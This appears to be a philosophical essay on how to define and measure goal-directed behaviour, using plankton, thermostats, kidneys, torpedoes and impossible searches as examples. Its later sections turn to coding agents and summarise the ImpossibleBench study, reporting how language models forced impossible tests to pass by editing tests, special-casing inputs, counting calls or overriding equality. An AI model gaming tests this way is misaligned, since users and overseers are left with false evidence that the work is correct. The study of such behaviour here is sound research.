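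A single movement can have different goals on different time scales. Wright described freshwater plankton that rise and sink during the day. He said experiments with lamps show that their goal is to keep the light around them roughly constant, while the function of the movement is to keep their oxygen supply constant. Okasha corrects the biology, suggesting that the advantage is more likely to be something like avoiding predators. In Sommerhoff's terms, the changing light is the coenetic variable of the daily movement, and constant light is its focal condition. Over many generations, the danger from predators that hunt by sight may have shaped the response, with survival as the focal condition. A lamp switched on at night would distinguish the two focal conditions, because the plankton would sink from the light whether or not predators were present.

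The evolutionary case is also the least secure. It requires that if the ancestors had lived in different surroundings, their descendants would have had a different trait, suited to those surroundings. But the lineage might have died out instead, and nobody can rerun its history to check. Biologists can compare related populations in different places, which gives good but indirect evidence.

Even when the relation holds, it may not show that anything has a goal. Okasha takes Darwinism to rule out goal-directed evolution, while allowing that organisms are goal-directed. Suppose moths on dark bark evolved dark wings, and would have evolved pale ones on pale bark. Their colour then meets Sommerhoff's conditions for directive correlation with respect to concealment. Either natural selection has concealment as a goal, which most biologists would deny, or directive correlation is not enough for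 having a goal. Sommerhoff could answer that the relation belongs to the moth's colour and its surroundings, not to evolution as a process. That avoids giving evolution a goal, but it attributes one to a colour, even though a colour doesn't do anything.

### The clock and the lucky hit

Writers on purposive behaviour disagree about whether clocks show it. Rosenblueth and his colleagues said that a clock's movement was not purposeful. Okasha reports that Nagel criticised the biologist Ernst Mayr, who explained goal-directedness by an inner program, for wanting to count the workings of a clock as goal-directed.

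Taken literally, Braithwaite's definition supports Mayr. Suppose the goal is for a clock's hands to point to twelve at noon. A steel pendulum rod lengthens in a warm room, so the pendulum swings slightly more slowly and the clock loses about half a second a day for each extra degree Celsius. If the clock is set at midnight, its hands will still point to twelve at noon, to the nearest minute, whether the room is cold or warm. Temperature affects the chain of events, so the same outcome occurs under different conditions, and *V* has more than one member. But the clock does nothing to correct for temperature, and its hands reach twelve on time only because temperature barely affects its speed.

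Sommerhoff's relation excludes this clock, because the clock makes no response that varies with the temperature and offsets its effects. But the relation appears to include some old clocks whose pendulums are made of steel and brass rods, arranged so that the steel lowers the bob as it expands and the brass raises it. The temperature is then the coenetic variable, the expansion of the steel is the condition to be offset, the expansion of the brass is the response, and a steady rate is the focal condition. If the brass had its length at 25 degrees while the steel had its length at 10, the clock would run fast. So the pendulum is goal-directed by this standard, though only to a low degree, since it offsets changes of temperature and very little else. People who accept that a thermostat has a goal will probably accept that the pendulum has one, but anyone who thinks a goal requires more than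 this kind of compensation will conclude that the relation is too broad.

Luck is a clearer test, and Sommerhoff's relation handles it correctly. Suppose a torpedo's rudder has jammed at 10 degrees left and the ship happens to be 20 degrees to the left. The torpedo hits, but the rudder would have stayed where it was had the ship been elsewhere, so there is no directive correlation. Braithwaite's definition gives the same answer if the observer counts only the three bearings, since the jammed torpedo hits at only one of them. The definition also separates lucky fit from adaptation in organisms. A brown insect that the wind carries to an island of brown rock is as well hidden as one whose ancestors evolved there, but the windblown insect would have been just as brown had it landed on a green island.

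Luck can still mislead the observer. If a faulty torpedo sets its rudder at random to one of the three angles, it has a 1 in 27 chance (about 4 per cent) of hitting all three ships when each bearing is tried once. The observer would then credit it with a correlation it does not have, and would discover the mistake only by repeating the trials.

Suppose a factory accident crosses the wires of a badly designed torpedo so that its rudder matches the ship's bearing every time. Sommerhoff's relation holds in full, even though the torpedo's reliable success began with luck. Tugby reports that theorists in this tradition generally accept such cases as goal-directed, because they ascribe a goal to a system based on how its parts are organised now, not how they came to be that way. This view makes good sense of the torpedo, but it fits less easily with Sommerhoff's account of evolutionary adaptation,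 in which the match between an organism and its surroundings counts as a directive correlation only because of what happened to its ancestors.

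## Recovery from disturbance and the independence of parts

Sommerhoff defined purpose by the fit between a response and its surroundings. Nagel kept Sommerhoff's requirement of independent variables but focused mainly on how a change in one part of the system makes up for a change in another. He set out this account in *The Structure of Science* (1961) and revised it in a lecture, "Goal-Directed Processes in Biology" (1977), where he called it the system-property view. Okasha quotes Nagel's summary that a system is goal-directed "in virtue of the organization of its parts".

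### Compensating changes

In the 1961 version, Nagel described a system *S* by its state variables, the quantities that together determine whether *S* is in the goal state *G*. With only two variables, *A* and *B*, his conditions amount to the following:

1. *S* is in *G*, and whether it stays there depends on the values of *A* and *B*.
2. *A* changes in such a way that *S* would leave *G* if *B* stayed the same. Nagel called this a primary variation.
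3. The change in *A* causes a change in *B*, and with both new values *S* is still in *G*.
4. The change in *B* would have taken *S* out of *G* if *A* had stayed the same.

Body temperature illustrates this. According to the encyclopedia article *Homeostasis*, it normally stays close to 98.6°F (37°C), and when it rises the body sweats and slows its metabolism. Let *A* be the heat a person produces and *B* the heat they lose. At rest, both are about 100 watts. A brisk walk might raise production to 300 watts. If the loss stayed at 100, the extra heat would warm a 70-kilogram person by about 3°C in an hour, so the walk is a primary variation. But the walker sweats, and evaporating about 0.3 litres of sweat an hour carries the extra heat away. Someone who lost 300 watts while lying still would cool by about 3°C an hour, so the fourth condition holds too.

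The fourth condition ensures that the change in *B* is a correction. It resembles Sommerhoff's requirement that each response fail in circumstances that call for a different one. All four conditions hold only within limits. For example, sweat barely evaporates in hot, humid air. A person who is still too hot may then move into the shade or get into water. To count these actions as compensation, an observer has to include more than sweat glands in the system.

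### Plasticity, persistence and orthogonality

Nagel's main example in 1977 was the proportion of water in the blood, which is about 90 per cent. In Bedau's simplified account, in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, the kidneys take water out of the blood, the muscles release water into it, and both rates change when the proportion moves away from 90 per cent. Nagel had adapted the example from the physiologist Walter Cannon's work on homeostasis. Bich and Menatti (2025) note in *Homeostasis and Health* that cybernetics adopted and reframed the idea of homeostasis.

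Suppose a person has 5 kilograms of blood, 4.5 of them water, and half a kilogram of water from a drink enters the blood. The proportion rises to about 91 per cent, and the kidneys must remove the whole half kilogram to bring it back. If the person instead loses half a kilogram of water by sweating, the proportion falls to about 89 per cent, and the muscles must supply the difference. (Other tissues would share the water in a real body, so the swings would be smaller.)

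The system that regulates water in the blood has plasticity, because it reaches 90 per cent water from above or below and uses different organs to do so. It has persistence, because it corrects the proportion after a drink or a hot afternoon. Persistence is close to the second and third of Nagel's 1961 conditions. His remaining requirement was orthogonality, the independence of the variables, which means that, within limits, any value of one must be compatible with any value of the others at the same moment. The amount of water in the blood and the rate at which the kidneys remove it meet this requirement, since a person whose kidneys have failed can have far too much water in the blood and still excrete none.

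### Intentions and programs

Nagel defended this view against two others. One is the intentional view, which is modelled on deliberate human action and holds that a process is goal-directed because an agent intends the goal. This avoids backward causation, since the intention comes before the action. Nagel objected that the view cannot account for goals in organisms without intentions, in organs or in machines. Woodfield had tried to extend the model to inner states that resemble desires, but Nagel replied that a tadpole develops into a frog although nothing in its genes much resembles a desire to be one. Okasha finds this convincing.

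Mayr (1992), in *The Idea of Teleology*, defined a program as coded or prearranged information that controls a process and leads it toward a goal. The program exists physically before the process starts, so Mayr's program view also avoids backward causation. A closed program has all its instructions in the DNA, while an open program takes in further information during life, as when a gosling hatches ready to follow a parent and learns from experience what to follow. Mayr contrasted programmed processes with those that reach an end only through natural laws, such as the cooling of hot iron.

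Suppes (2012), in *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures Teleology Revisited*, lists several of Nagel's objections to Mayr's notion of a program. Nagel argued that the distinction between open and closed programs is hard to apply, and that the notion would cover radioactive decay. He also argued that a program can control a process that has no goal, such as the knee jerk, which lacks persistence. If a doctor taps the knee while someone holds the foot down, the leg does not kick in some other way.

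Mayr answered that every piece of uranium decays according to the same law, whereas programs are highly specific. He also rejected predictability as the test of a program, since a stone that falls on a mountain and kills someone was not programmed to kill. He granted that some reflexes have goals, such as the blink that protects an eye, but said that the knee jerk may be an irrelevant property of certain nerves, like the sound of a heartbeat. This last reply weakens his position, because inherited wiring produces both reflexes. If only the blink has a goal, something other than the program must make the difference. Mayr suggests the difference is that the blink is adaptive.

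Nagel's main objection was that we cannot observe the program. Okasha answers that how we recognise a goal-directed process is a separate question from what makes it goal-directed. Similarly, physicians diagnosed malaria from its fevers long before anyone saw the parasite, yet infection with the parasite is what makes an illness malaria. Mayr could say that a program is what makes a process goal-directed, even if we recognise the process by its behaviour, and he did say that biologists infer programs from behaviour. But other evidence eventually confirmed that the parasite existed, and a program known only from the behaviour it is supposed to explain would explain very little. Okasha also doubts that the genome is a program at all, since whether a gene is active often depends on conditions outside the organism.

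Suppes (1980), in *Review of Ernest Nagel, Teleology Revisited*, saw no inconsistency between the system-property view and the program view. That is right if the first is a definition of goal-directedness and the second is an explanation of what produces it in organisms. If both are definitions, they conflict over whether the knee jerk is goal-directed.

### The ball in the bowl

A ball pushed up the side of a bowl rolls back to the bottom. It returns from any side, so it has plasticity, and it returns after any push too weak to send it over the rim, so it has persistence. Yet hardly anyone would say the ball has a goal. Nagel conceded that persistence and plasticity alone would cover nearly every process that restores an equilibrium, which would make the concept of goal-directedness superfluous.

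He excluded the ball because its displacement and the force that returns it are not independent. Suppose the ball weighs 10 grams and the bottom of the bowl has a radius of curvature of 10 centimetres. When the ball is 1 centimetre from the centre, the force pulling it back is about 0.01 newtons, and at 2 centimetres it is about twice that. Nobody can move the ball to 1 centimetre and leave the force at zero, because gravity and the shape of the bowl determine the force at each position.

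But a similar argument excludes healthy kidneys. As long as they work, the amount of excess water determines how much they remove, and persistence depends on that connection. Woodfield pressed this kind of objection, and Nagel answered by discounting any connection that the system itself provides. His example was the governor of a steam engine, a pair of weighted arms that spin with the engine and spread apart as it speeds up, reducing the supply of steam. Once someone disconnects the governor, any engine speed is compatible with any spread of the arms, because the connection between them comes from the linkage rather than a law of nature.

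The amended condition also depends on something inside the system, although Nagel's account is supposed to rest on behaviour. Imagine a flat tray with a sensor that detects where a ball is, wired to a motor that tilts the tray toward the centre. The slope is 1 in 10 when the ball is 1 centimetre from the centre and 2 in 10 when it is 2 centimetres away. If the motor is quick enough, the ball moves almost exactly as it would in the bowl. The tray meets Nagel's condition, because with the wire cut the ball can lie anywhere while the tray is at any angle, but the bowl does not. Someone who could see only the ball could not tell which device it was in, however often they pushed it. They would have to know about the wire or be able to cut it, though finding a wire is easier than finding a program.

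### Bedau's pendulums

Bedau argues that Nagel never made clear which variables must be independent, and that no answer works. He tries several conditions and finds a counterexample to each.

| Proposed condition | Case that it gets wrong |
|---|---|
| At least two independent variables govern the system | Includes a pendulum on a rubber band whose length changes with the temperature |
| At least two independent restoring forces act on it | Includes a pendulum with a steel bob that swings above a magnet |
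| Its restoring forces are independent but coordinated | Excludes the kidneys and muscles, since each responds only to the water in the blood |
| Its disturbing and restoring forces are independent | Excludes most systems that do have goals, as long as they work |
| They are independent apart from the connection the system provides | Includes the ball in the bowl, since slicing off the sides breaks the connection |
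| The connection between them is not simple and direct | Includes a pendulum whose rubber band warms and cools with the traffic on the Golden Gate Bridge |

The bowl in the fifth row is the most serious case for Nagel, because that condition is his final one. Bedau is right that a bowl without sides no longer returns the ball, so its structure matters as well as gravity. But the 1961 conditions suggest a difference between the bowl and the governor. The governor's arms change position when the engine speeds up, whereas nothing in the bowl changes when someone pushes the ball. The force that returns the ball depends only on where the ball is. If *A* and *B* have to be states of different parts, the bowl fails the third condition. The pendulums with the rubber band and the magnet fail it too, because the band changes length but not because the bob has moved, and the magnet does not change at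 all.

A chemical buffer shows why this reading still needs orthogonality. Adding 0.01 moles of a strong acid to a litre of pure water lowers its pH from 7 to 2. If the litre already contains 0.1 moles each of acetic acid and acetate, the pH falls only from about 4.76 to 4.67, because the acetate takes up nearly all the added hydrogen ions. One part of the liquid compensates for a change in another, yet the liquid does not seem to have a goal. Orthogonality excludes it because, by a law of chemical equilibrium, the ratio of acetate to acetic acid fixes the acidity. The two requirements together handle more cases than either does alone, though someone might still build a counterexample to both.

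Bedau expects that somebody always could. He himself thinks the ball lacks a goal because its return to the bottom of the bowl doesn't benefit anything. If an animal had a ball-and-bowl organ that it used to sense when it was losing its balance, the ball would move exactly as before, but its movement would now benefit the animal. Bedau thinks the ball would then be part of a goal-directed system. He adds in a note that it may be enough for somebody to believe the behaviour is of value or intend it to be.

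When the animal comes to depend on the organ, the organ clearly acquires a function. Okasha distinguishes functions from goals using a stag's antlers: it makes sense to ask what they are for, but not what their goal is. Similarly, the ball in the organ is for detecting tilt, while the goal of staying upright belongs to the animal, which shifts its weight when the ball moves. Benefit to the animal may therefore explain why we say the organ is for something, without explaining what makes the animal's behaviour goal-directed.

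### Independence and description

Whether a system meets Nagel's condition also depends on which variables the observer uses to describe it. Bedau grants that requiring two independent variables excludes the ball, but this holds only if we describe the ball by its displacement and the force on it. A physicist would usually describe it by its position and velocity, and since a ball at any position can have any velocity, it would then meet the condition. The observer therefore has to know which variables represent the disturbance and which represent the correction, and this requires already having some idea of what the system is supposed to correct.

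According to Suppes, Nagel required only that the variables be free of any connection through *known* laws of nature, which Suppes regards as an honest admission of the state of science. Nagel had written in 1961 that scientists once classed falling bodies and rising smoke as goal-directed, on the theory that each sought its natural place, and reclassified them when physics improved. He thought it an open question whether the current distinction always has an objective basis. It seems better to say that smoke never had a goal and people were mistaken about it than to say that a discovery deprived it of one, as could happen if independence really were relative to what people know.

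Suppes adds examples from engineering to Nagel's remark about perspective. Operational research and control theory use physics in the service of goals, with mathematical methods such as linear programming that find the best way to meet a stated aim. He also expected robots, made mostly of non-biological materials, to work on purposeful principles. These examples do not refute orthogonality, but they show that goal language has a place in the physical sciences as well as in biology. They also show that such language proves little by itself. An engineer can describe a heating system as minimising the gap between the room's temperature and the setting on the dial, but a physicist can equally describe a ball in a bowl as settling where its height is least. Nagel pointed out that classical mechanics allows such formulations. The heating system differs from the ball in how its parts connect.

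### Four cases

| | Plasticity | Persistence | Independence | Program in Mayr's sense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat with heater | Yes, from different starting temperatures | Yes, it reheats a draughty room | Yes, with the wire cut the heater can be on or off at any temperature | No, he counted machines only as analogues |
| Kidneys and muscles | Yes, from too much water or too little | Yes | Yes, failed kidneys do not respond to excess water | Yes |
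| Knee reflex | No, a tap produces a kick | No | Yes, a damaged nerve allows a tap without a kick | Yes, though perhaps a useless by-product |
| Tadpole | Yes, within limits | Yes, within limits | Unclear | Yes |

The knee reflex meets the independence condition but fails on persistence, so independence cannot replace the other two conditions. Its place in the table also depends on how much of the body one considers. The tap briefly stretches the thigh muscle, which contracts in response and makes the leg kick. Physiologists generally think that the same reflex helps people stand, because when a knee starts to give way, the muscle stretches and its contraction straightens the leg. In someone who is standing, the reflex is therefore part of a system that persists, with an upright posture as its goal. Mayr may have dismissed the reflex too quickly for this reason, although Nagel was right about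 the leg of a patient on a doctor's table.

The tadpole is harder to classify because it is not yet in the goal state. The 1961 conditions listed above apply to it only if we change "in *G*" to "on a course toward *G*". Mayr notes that development is in constant danger of going off course and that corrective processes usually bring it back, which is evidence of persistence. But to test for independence we would need to list the tadpole's state variables and say which disturbances they offset. Nagel called its development goal-directed without such a list, so his judgement came before the test, which could at most confirm it.

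Okasha doubts that the things in such a table have much in common. Knowing how a kidney regulates water does not help us understand how a tadpole becomes a frog. He also points out that people, the clearest examples of agents with goals, often meet the conditions poorly. Someone who goes out for milk, finds the shop shut and walks home has not persisted or tried another route, but was still trying to buy milk.

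## Goals that are absent, impossible or in competition

The shopper who came home without milk wanted something real that the shop would normally have sold. People also search for things that do not exist and attempt things that cannot be done, and behaviour that stops short of any goal may fit several goals equally well. These cases are a problem for the outward criteria, which rely on the goal, or on systems reaching it, to identify what behaviour is directed toward.

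### Searches for things that do not exist

Alchemists spent centuries looking for the philosopher's stone, a substance that was supposed to turn base metals into gold. Israel Scheffler used searches like this against the feedback account of purpose in *Thoughts on teleology* (1958). His objection, which Lee and McShea call the problem of the missing goal-object, amounts to this:

1. According to the feedback account, behaviour is goal-directed only if signals from the goal modify it.
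2. Something that does not exist sends no signals.
3. The philosopher's stone does not exist.
4. The alchemists' search for it was goal-directed.
5. The feedback account is therefore wrong.

The same cases are a problem for Braithwaite's account. Tugby points out that a system cannot reach a goal by several routes if the goal never exists, so behaviour directed toward it cannot be plastic. In Braithwaite's terms, the set of conditions under which the alchemist succeeds is empty.

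One reply is that a goal is a condition, not an object, as in the 1943 definition. When a room is at 15 degrees and its thermostat is set to 20, the warm room does not exist yet and sends no signals. The thermostat responds to the current air temperature. If the first premise requires only information about the present condition, a missing object is no more of a problem than a room that has not warmed up.

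The negative-feedback account works for the thermostat but only partly for a search. Suppose a program searches a list of 1,000 names for one that is not there. Each mismatch sends it on to the next name, so the result of one step controls the next. But there is no distance to the goal for negative feedback to reduce, because the last name on the list is no closer to the missing one than the first. Similarly, each failed recipe rules out one possibility without bringing the alchemist nearer to the philosopher's stone. Such searches are goal-directed without negative feedback toward their final goal, although feedback may control steps along the way, such as heating a furnace to the right temperature.

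### Goals that nothing could reach

An observer could discover what the program is looking for by adding names to the list and seeing which one makes it stop. This works because the missing name could have been there. But for some goals, no change of circumstances would help. For centuries, people tried to construct a square with exactly the same area as a given circle, using only a ruler and compass. In 1882, Ferdinand von Lindemann proved that this is impossible.

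The philosopher Douglas Ehring raised impossible goals as an objection to Nagel in 1984. With the reason that Lee and McShea give for it, the argument is:

1. According to Nagel, a system is directed toward a goal only if it can adjust its variables to a combination that achieves the goal.
2. No combination achieves an impossible goal.
3. Some behaviour is directed toward impossible goals.
4. Nagel's account therefore leaves out some goal-directed behaviour.

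Treating an impossible goal as a condition does not help, because nothing could ever be in that condition. A defender of Nagel might require only that the system move closer to the goal, which someone trying to square the circle can do. Given a circle of radius 1, whose area is π, they can use ruler and compass to construct a square with an area of 355/113, which differs from π by less than one part in ten million. But every such improvement also fits the more modest, achievable goal of constructing a square that is accurate enough.

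An observer could still tell the two goals apart by giving the person a very accurate construction. If the person stops looking, a close approximation was enough. If they keep looking however small the error becomes, they are probably after an exact square. This test uses Russell's first mark of purposive behaviour, that action stops at the goal, in reverse, by inferring the goal from what makes the person stop. It provides evidence about an impossible goal, but Nagel's definition still excludes such goals because it requires that the system be able to reach them.

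### One behaviour, several goals

Behaviour that falls short of a possible goal raises a different difficulty. Braithwaite could have allowed for failure by no longer requiring that the behaviour actually reach its goal. In *The Anatomy of Inquiry* (1963), Scheffler argued that this would leave too many candidates. His example, as Tugby reports it, is a cat crouching in front of a mousehole from which nothing emerges:

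1. Suppose that behaviour is directed toward whatever it would have reached in other circumstances.
2. If a mouse had appeared, the cat would have caught it.
3. If a bowl of cream had appeared within range, the cat would have got the cream.
4. The crouching is therefore directed toward the cream as much as toward the mouse.

In Tugby's example, a baby cries at night while his parents sleep, and nobody comes. He may have wanted milk, play or a cuddle. Tugby argues that if a goal is only a pattern of behaviour, and the behaviour fits all three, then there is no fact for us to discover about which goal the baby had. Appealing to the baby's intention would settle the matter, but Braithwaite and Nagel were trying to explain purpose without assuming intentions.

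### What the system would do if conditions allowed

The obvious repair is to specify the circumstances more carefully. Scheffler also described a dog trapped in a cave, pawing at the door. Even if the door never opens, we can still say the dog's goal is to get out, because it would leave if someone opened the door.

The philosopher Lowell Nissen objected that this may be false even when the dog's goal is to get out. In Tugby's version, the dog feels freezing air on its nose and decides to stay inside. Nissen also imagined a person who wants to unlock a door but would give up if the lock looked intimidating. Adding "provided the goal does not change" would make the definition circular, because it would define goals in terms of goals. Adding "unless something prevents it" would make it trivial, because any behaviour reaches any outcome unless something prevents it.

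Tugby considers a repair that the philosopher David Lewis proposed for definitions of fragility and similar properties, which is to require that the relevant internal properties stay the same throughout. This would deal with the dog, whose state of mind changes, but not with Ehring's bird of prey, which systematically misses and only wounds its victims. Tugby suggests that strange shadows might be disorienting the bird. It could then go on wounding its prey without any internal change, and an observer who relied on what it does, or would do, in those surroundings would conclude that wounding was its goal.

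These examples refute a definition of purposive behaviour, but they are much weaker objections to a method of testing for it. An experimenter can open the cave on a warm day as well as a cold one, and can watch the bird hunt where there are no shadows. A single test may mislead for a reason unrelated to the goal, and further tests can reveal that reason.

Sommerhoff's requirement that the response vary with the circumstances also gives a better answer to the cream objection. If someone moved the smell of mice to a hole on the other side of the room and the cat went to crouch there, its position would depend on where the mice seemed to be. Moving the cream from one cupboard to another would make no difference to where it crouches. The cat would go for cream if it saw some, but it would do so from the sofa as well, so its taste for cream doesn't explain why it is crouching at the hole. Scheffler's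 first step goes wrong because it takes account only of what the behaviour could lead to, and not also of what the behaviour depends on.

This repair does not work for impossible goals. There are no circumstances in which anyone could square the circle, and so none in which to consider what a person would do. On the usual logic of such statements, anything follows from an impossible supposition, so "if it were possible, he would succeed" is true of everyone. Tugby prefers to treat goal-directedness as a real power that explains what a system would do, rather than as a set of facts about what it would do. He admits that it is unclear whether his theory can handle impossible goals either.

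### A goal fixed by an internal state

A third reply is that something inside the system determines its goal. The philosopher Fred Adams argued in 1979 that the signal in negative feedback comes from a representation of the target, not the target itself. In a thermostat, the position of the dial would represent the target temperature. This covers all the difficult cases, since an alchemist can have an idea of the stone, and a geometer an idea of the exact square, whether or not either could exist.

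Suppose a thermostat is set to 20 degrees, but its heater is too weak for a large hall and the temperature never rises above 15. Like the torpedo that settled 2 metres off its line, the hall never reaches the goal, but here an observer can read the goal from the dial. Without seeing the dial, the observer could still find the goal by bringing in more heaters and noting the temperature at which the thermostat switched its own heater off.

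Tugby objects that a thermostat has nothing like a mind and so cannot literally represent anything. He adds that if representing something means being about it in the way a thought is, the account may explain purpose by something that already involves purpose. A defender could drop the word "represent" and say only that the dial setting controls when the heater switches off. That is enough for the thermostat but not clearly for the alchemist, whose idea has to be of the stone in particular.

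It is also hard in practice to use an inner state as evidence of a goal, because one has to know which state it is and that it controls the behaviour. With a thermostat, one can test this by turning the dial and seeing what happens. A language-model agent's task is written in its input, but this does not show that the text controls what the agent does. One has to test that too, by changing the text and seeing whether the behaviour changes.

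### Changing the surroundings to separate the candidates

Experiments can separate goals that normally go together, as Wright's lamps did for the plankton. The parents of the crying baby can offer him milk and, if he keeps crying, pick him up. In each case, the experimenter lists the possible goals and creates circumstances in which they call for different behaviour.

An agent is asked to write software. It has a specification that describes in ordinary language what the software should do, and a set of tests, which are short programs that run the code and check its output. The scaffold returns the code to the agent whenever a test fails, until all the tests pass or the agent runs out of attempts. The agent's goal could be to meet the specification, to make the tests pass, or to end the task as soon as possible. If the tests are sound, an agent with either of the first two goals has to write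 the same correct code, and an agent with the third will write it too if it has no quicker way to pass the tests.

The table shows three ways of changing the situation. The exit in the second and third rows is an option to stop and hand the task back to a person.

| Changed condition | Meet the specification | Make the tests pass | End the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test contradicts the specification, no exit | Writes correct code and leaves that test failing | Forces a pass | Forces a pass, since this ends the task soonest |
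| One test contradicts the specification, with an exit | Takes the exit and reports the test | Forces a pass | Takes the exit |
| All tests are sound, with an exit | Writes correct code | Writes correct code | Takes the exit |

No single row separates all three goals, but each goal has its own pattern across the rows. The exit matters because, without it, passing the tests is a step towards ending the task. Okasha suspects that when several outcomes lie along one causal chain, calling one of them "the" goal is partly a matter of convention. That is reasonable when each outcome leads to the next, but an exit lets the task end without a pass.

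The table can only distinguish the goals that somebody thought to include, and it assumes that the agent notices the contradiction. Real agents may also behave differently from one task to the next, in which case an observer gets a rate instead of a yes or no. Any attempt to measure goal-directedness is also affected by how finely the observer chooses to describe the candidate goals.

### ImpossibleBench

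*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) reports an experiment like the one in the first row. It used programming tasks from LiveCodeBench, which consists of self-contained algorithmic problems, and SWE-bench, which consists of real faults in large software projects. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4, altered the tests so that they conflicted with the specification. In the "one-off" version it changed one expected answer, so that a test might require 5 where the right answer was 4. In the "conflicting" version it kept the original check and added a contradictory one, so that the same input had to give both 4 and 5.

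Each version had 349 tasks from SWE-bench and 103 from LiveCodeBench. For SWE-bench, Zhong and colleagues discarded altered tests that passed with the known correct solution or with the code left unchanged. This removed 8.8 per cent of the one-off alterations and 3.4 per cent of the conflicting ones. They could not run this check on LiveCodeBench, which lacks standard solutions.

Zhong and colleagues ran eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Alibaba, all released in 2025. The models could read and edit the tests and submit up to ten times, and they received a report of the failures after each attempt. The standard instructions told them not to modify the tests, to stop if they found a flawed one, and not to shape the code to fit it. The researchers counted every pass as cheating.

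GPT-5 passed 76 per cent of the SWE-bench tasks with one changed answer. On the conflicting tasks, GPT-5 passed 54 per cent, Claude Opus 4.1 passed 50 per cent and o3 passed 49 per cent, and the average across all models was 38 per cent. Passes were much rarer on LiveCodeBench, where GPT-5 passed only 2.9 per cent of the tasks with one changed answer. Models were also more likely to pass the impossible version of a task if the original was easy, so they do not seem to pass impossible tasks only when the programming is too hard for them.

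The models used four methods to pass the tests. Some edited the tests. Others wrote code that recognised a particular test and returned the expected answer, or that counted how often it had run and changed its answer the second time. GPT-5 once made a value that counted as equal to any text, so that two contradictory checks both succeeded. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, GPT-5 and o3 used a mix of all four methods, whereas the Claude models and Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder edited the tests in more than 79 per cent of their passes. Preventing changes to the tests was particularly effective against Claude Opus 4.1. Opus 4.1 therefore showed less plasticity in passing the tests than a model that could switch to other methods.

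Zhong and colleagues also gave the models an exit, as in the second row, by telling them to submit a particular phrase if they found an error in the task. Submitting it ended the run at once. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, GPT-5's pass rate fell from 54 to 9 per cent and o3's from 49 to 12. The effect on Claude Opus 4.1 was much smaller. On the original tasks, which had sound tests, the exit reduced performance only a little, so the models cannot often have used it to avoid ordinary work.

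The results for GPT-5 and o3 do not match any column of the table. Both models often forced a pass when there was no exit, mostly did not when there was one, and usually did the work when the tests were sound. One explanation is that they were trying to reach an ending that was proper under the instructions, whether a pass or a report. Another is that the instructions about the exit made it clearer that errors were expected and that reporting them was acceptable. Offering an exit without mentioning errors would help to decide between these explanations. The results do count against the idea that these models were simply trying to end the task in the easiest way available.

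### What a pass does not settle

An agent can pass an impossible test only by editing the test or by writing code that departs from the specification. Zhong and colleagues treat both as the same fault, but they are different evidence about the agent's goals. In one of their examples, a test required two things to be different when they should have been the same. Claude Sonnet 3.7 reversed the check and added a comment explaining why it could not have been right as written. This broke a direct instruction not to touch the tests, but it made the test agree with the specification. The agent may have been trying to write correct code and make the tests agree with it. Most passes by the Claude models involved editing tests, so it matters how many of those edits were repairs of this kind. Running the finished code against the original, sound tests would help to show this, because an agent that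 repaired a test may also have written correct code.

The agent may also have taken the tests to be the real specification. Programmers often do this, because a test is more exact than a description. In another example, the task was to switch two settings in a database program from their old names to new ones, but the altered test expected the old name to take priority. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote code that satisfied the test and justified it as "backward compatibility", meaning that older software would still work. A second model checking for cheating accepted this. Zhong and colleagues say it is unclear whether Opus 4.1 invented the justification or misunderstood the task.

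This explanation is less plausible for the conflicting tasks. No sensible specification requires the same input to give two different answers, so an agent that passes both checks by counting calls can hardly have mistaken them for a description of what the software should do. GPT-5 passed 76 per cent of the one-off tasks and 54 per cent of the conflicting ones, as one would expect if some of the one-off passes came from trusting the tests. But the difference could equally arise because contradictory tests are harder to pass by any method.

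The wording of the instructions also made a large difference on the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks. GPT-5 and o3 both passed more than 85 per cent of the time when told to follow the specification and pass all the tests, which made passing part of the request. The rates stayed above 85 per cent when the request to pass the tests was left out, but fell to 1 per cent for GPT-5 and 33 per cent for o3 under the strict instructions. The wording mattered less on SWE-bench, where GPT-5 passed 66 per cent of the time under looser instructions and 54 per cent under strict ones.

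Even under the strict instructions, the agent had to decide whether a test was flawed. An experimenter could remove that uncertainty by telling the agent which test is wrong and asking it to leave that test failing. An agent that had mistaken the tests for the specification should then stop trying to pass that one. If it still forced the test to pass, that mistake could not explain its behaviour.

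## Measures of persistence, plasticity and goal-directedness

A pass rate like those in ImpossibleBench shows how often a model reached an outcome, but not how well it kept to its course or how direct its route was. Lee and McShea designed one measure of persistence and one of plasticity, both calculated from the route a system takes. They meant these measures for systems already agreed to be goal-directed, such as a bacterium swimming toward food, and set no score above which a system counts as having a goal. They hoped that measuring such systems would teach philosophers more than another attempt to define goal-directedness.

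### Persistence compared with chance

Lee and McShea call a move good if it brings the system closer to the goal. They measure persistence as

*P* = (*G*/*N* − *R*) / (1 − *R*)

where

- *N* is how many moves the system makes in all,
- *G* is how many of those moves are good, and
- *R* is the probability that a random move from the same place would be good.

*P* is 1 if every move is good, 0 if the system does no better than chance, and negative if it does worse.

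The correction for chance is needed because a system moving at random also makes some good moves. On an open line, half of all random moves are good, so *R* is 0.5, and a system that makes 70 good moves out of 100 has a *P* of 0.4. On a square grid, *R* depends on the position. A counter in the same row as the goal can move in four directions, but only one brings it closer, so *R* is 0.25. In a corner, both available moves may bring the counter closer. *R* is then 1 and *P* is undefined, because no move could be a mistake. Lee and McShea therefore calculate *P* separately for areas with similar conditions.

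*R* should also allow for forces unrelated to pursuing the goal, which is a problem in the case of Russell's rolling stone. Every move takes the stone closer to the bottom of the hill, so if *R* is 0.5, the stone scores a perfect 1. If the observer allows for gravity, *R* is 1 and the stone has no score. The formula does not determine which value of *R* is right, so it cannot replace Nagel's requirement of independence. It measures persistence only once someone has decided that the system has a goal.

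The formula does not include perturbations either. Lee and McShea reason that a disturbance moves the system to a new place, and that the system's persistence is its tendency to head for the goal from there. An undisturbed run therefore also has a *P*, although it does not test the system's ability to recover.

### Path efficiency

Lee and McShea call their second number plasticity, but it measures how direct a route is, so path efficiency is a better name. They record each run's starting distance from the goal and the length of its route. They then group runs with similar starting distances, take the median route length of each group, and fit a straight line to the medians. If the slope of the line is *S*, then

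*Q* = 1/*S*

If a system always goes straight to the goal, each extra unit of distance adds one unit to its route, so *S* and *Q* are both 1. If each extra unit of distance adds four units to the route, *Q* is 0.25.

Nagel and Sommerhoff asked whether a system can reach its goal from a variety of starting points. Lee and McShea thought this test would not distinguish between the cases they studied, because in one or two dimensions even something that moves at random will eventually reach the goal if nothing stops it. They asked instead how much longer the route becomes when the start is further from the goal.

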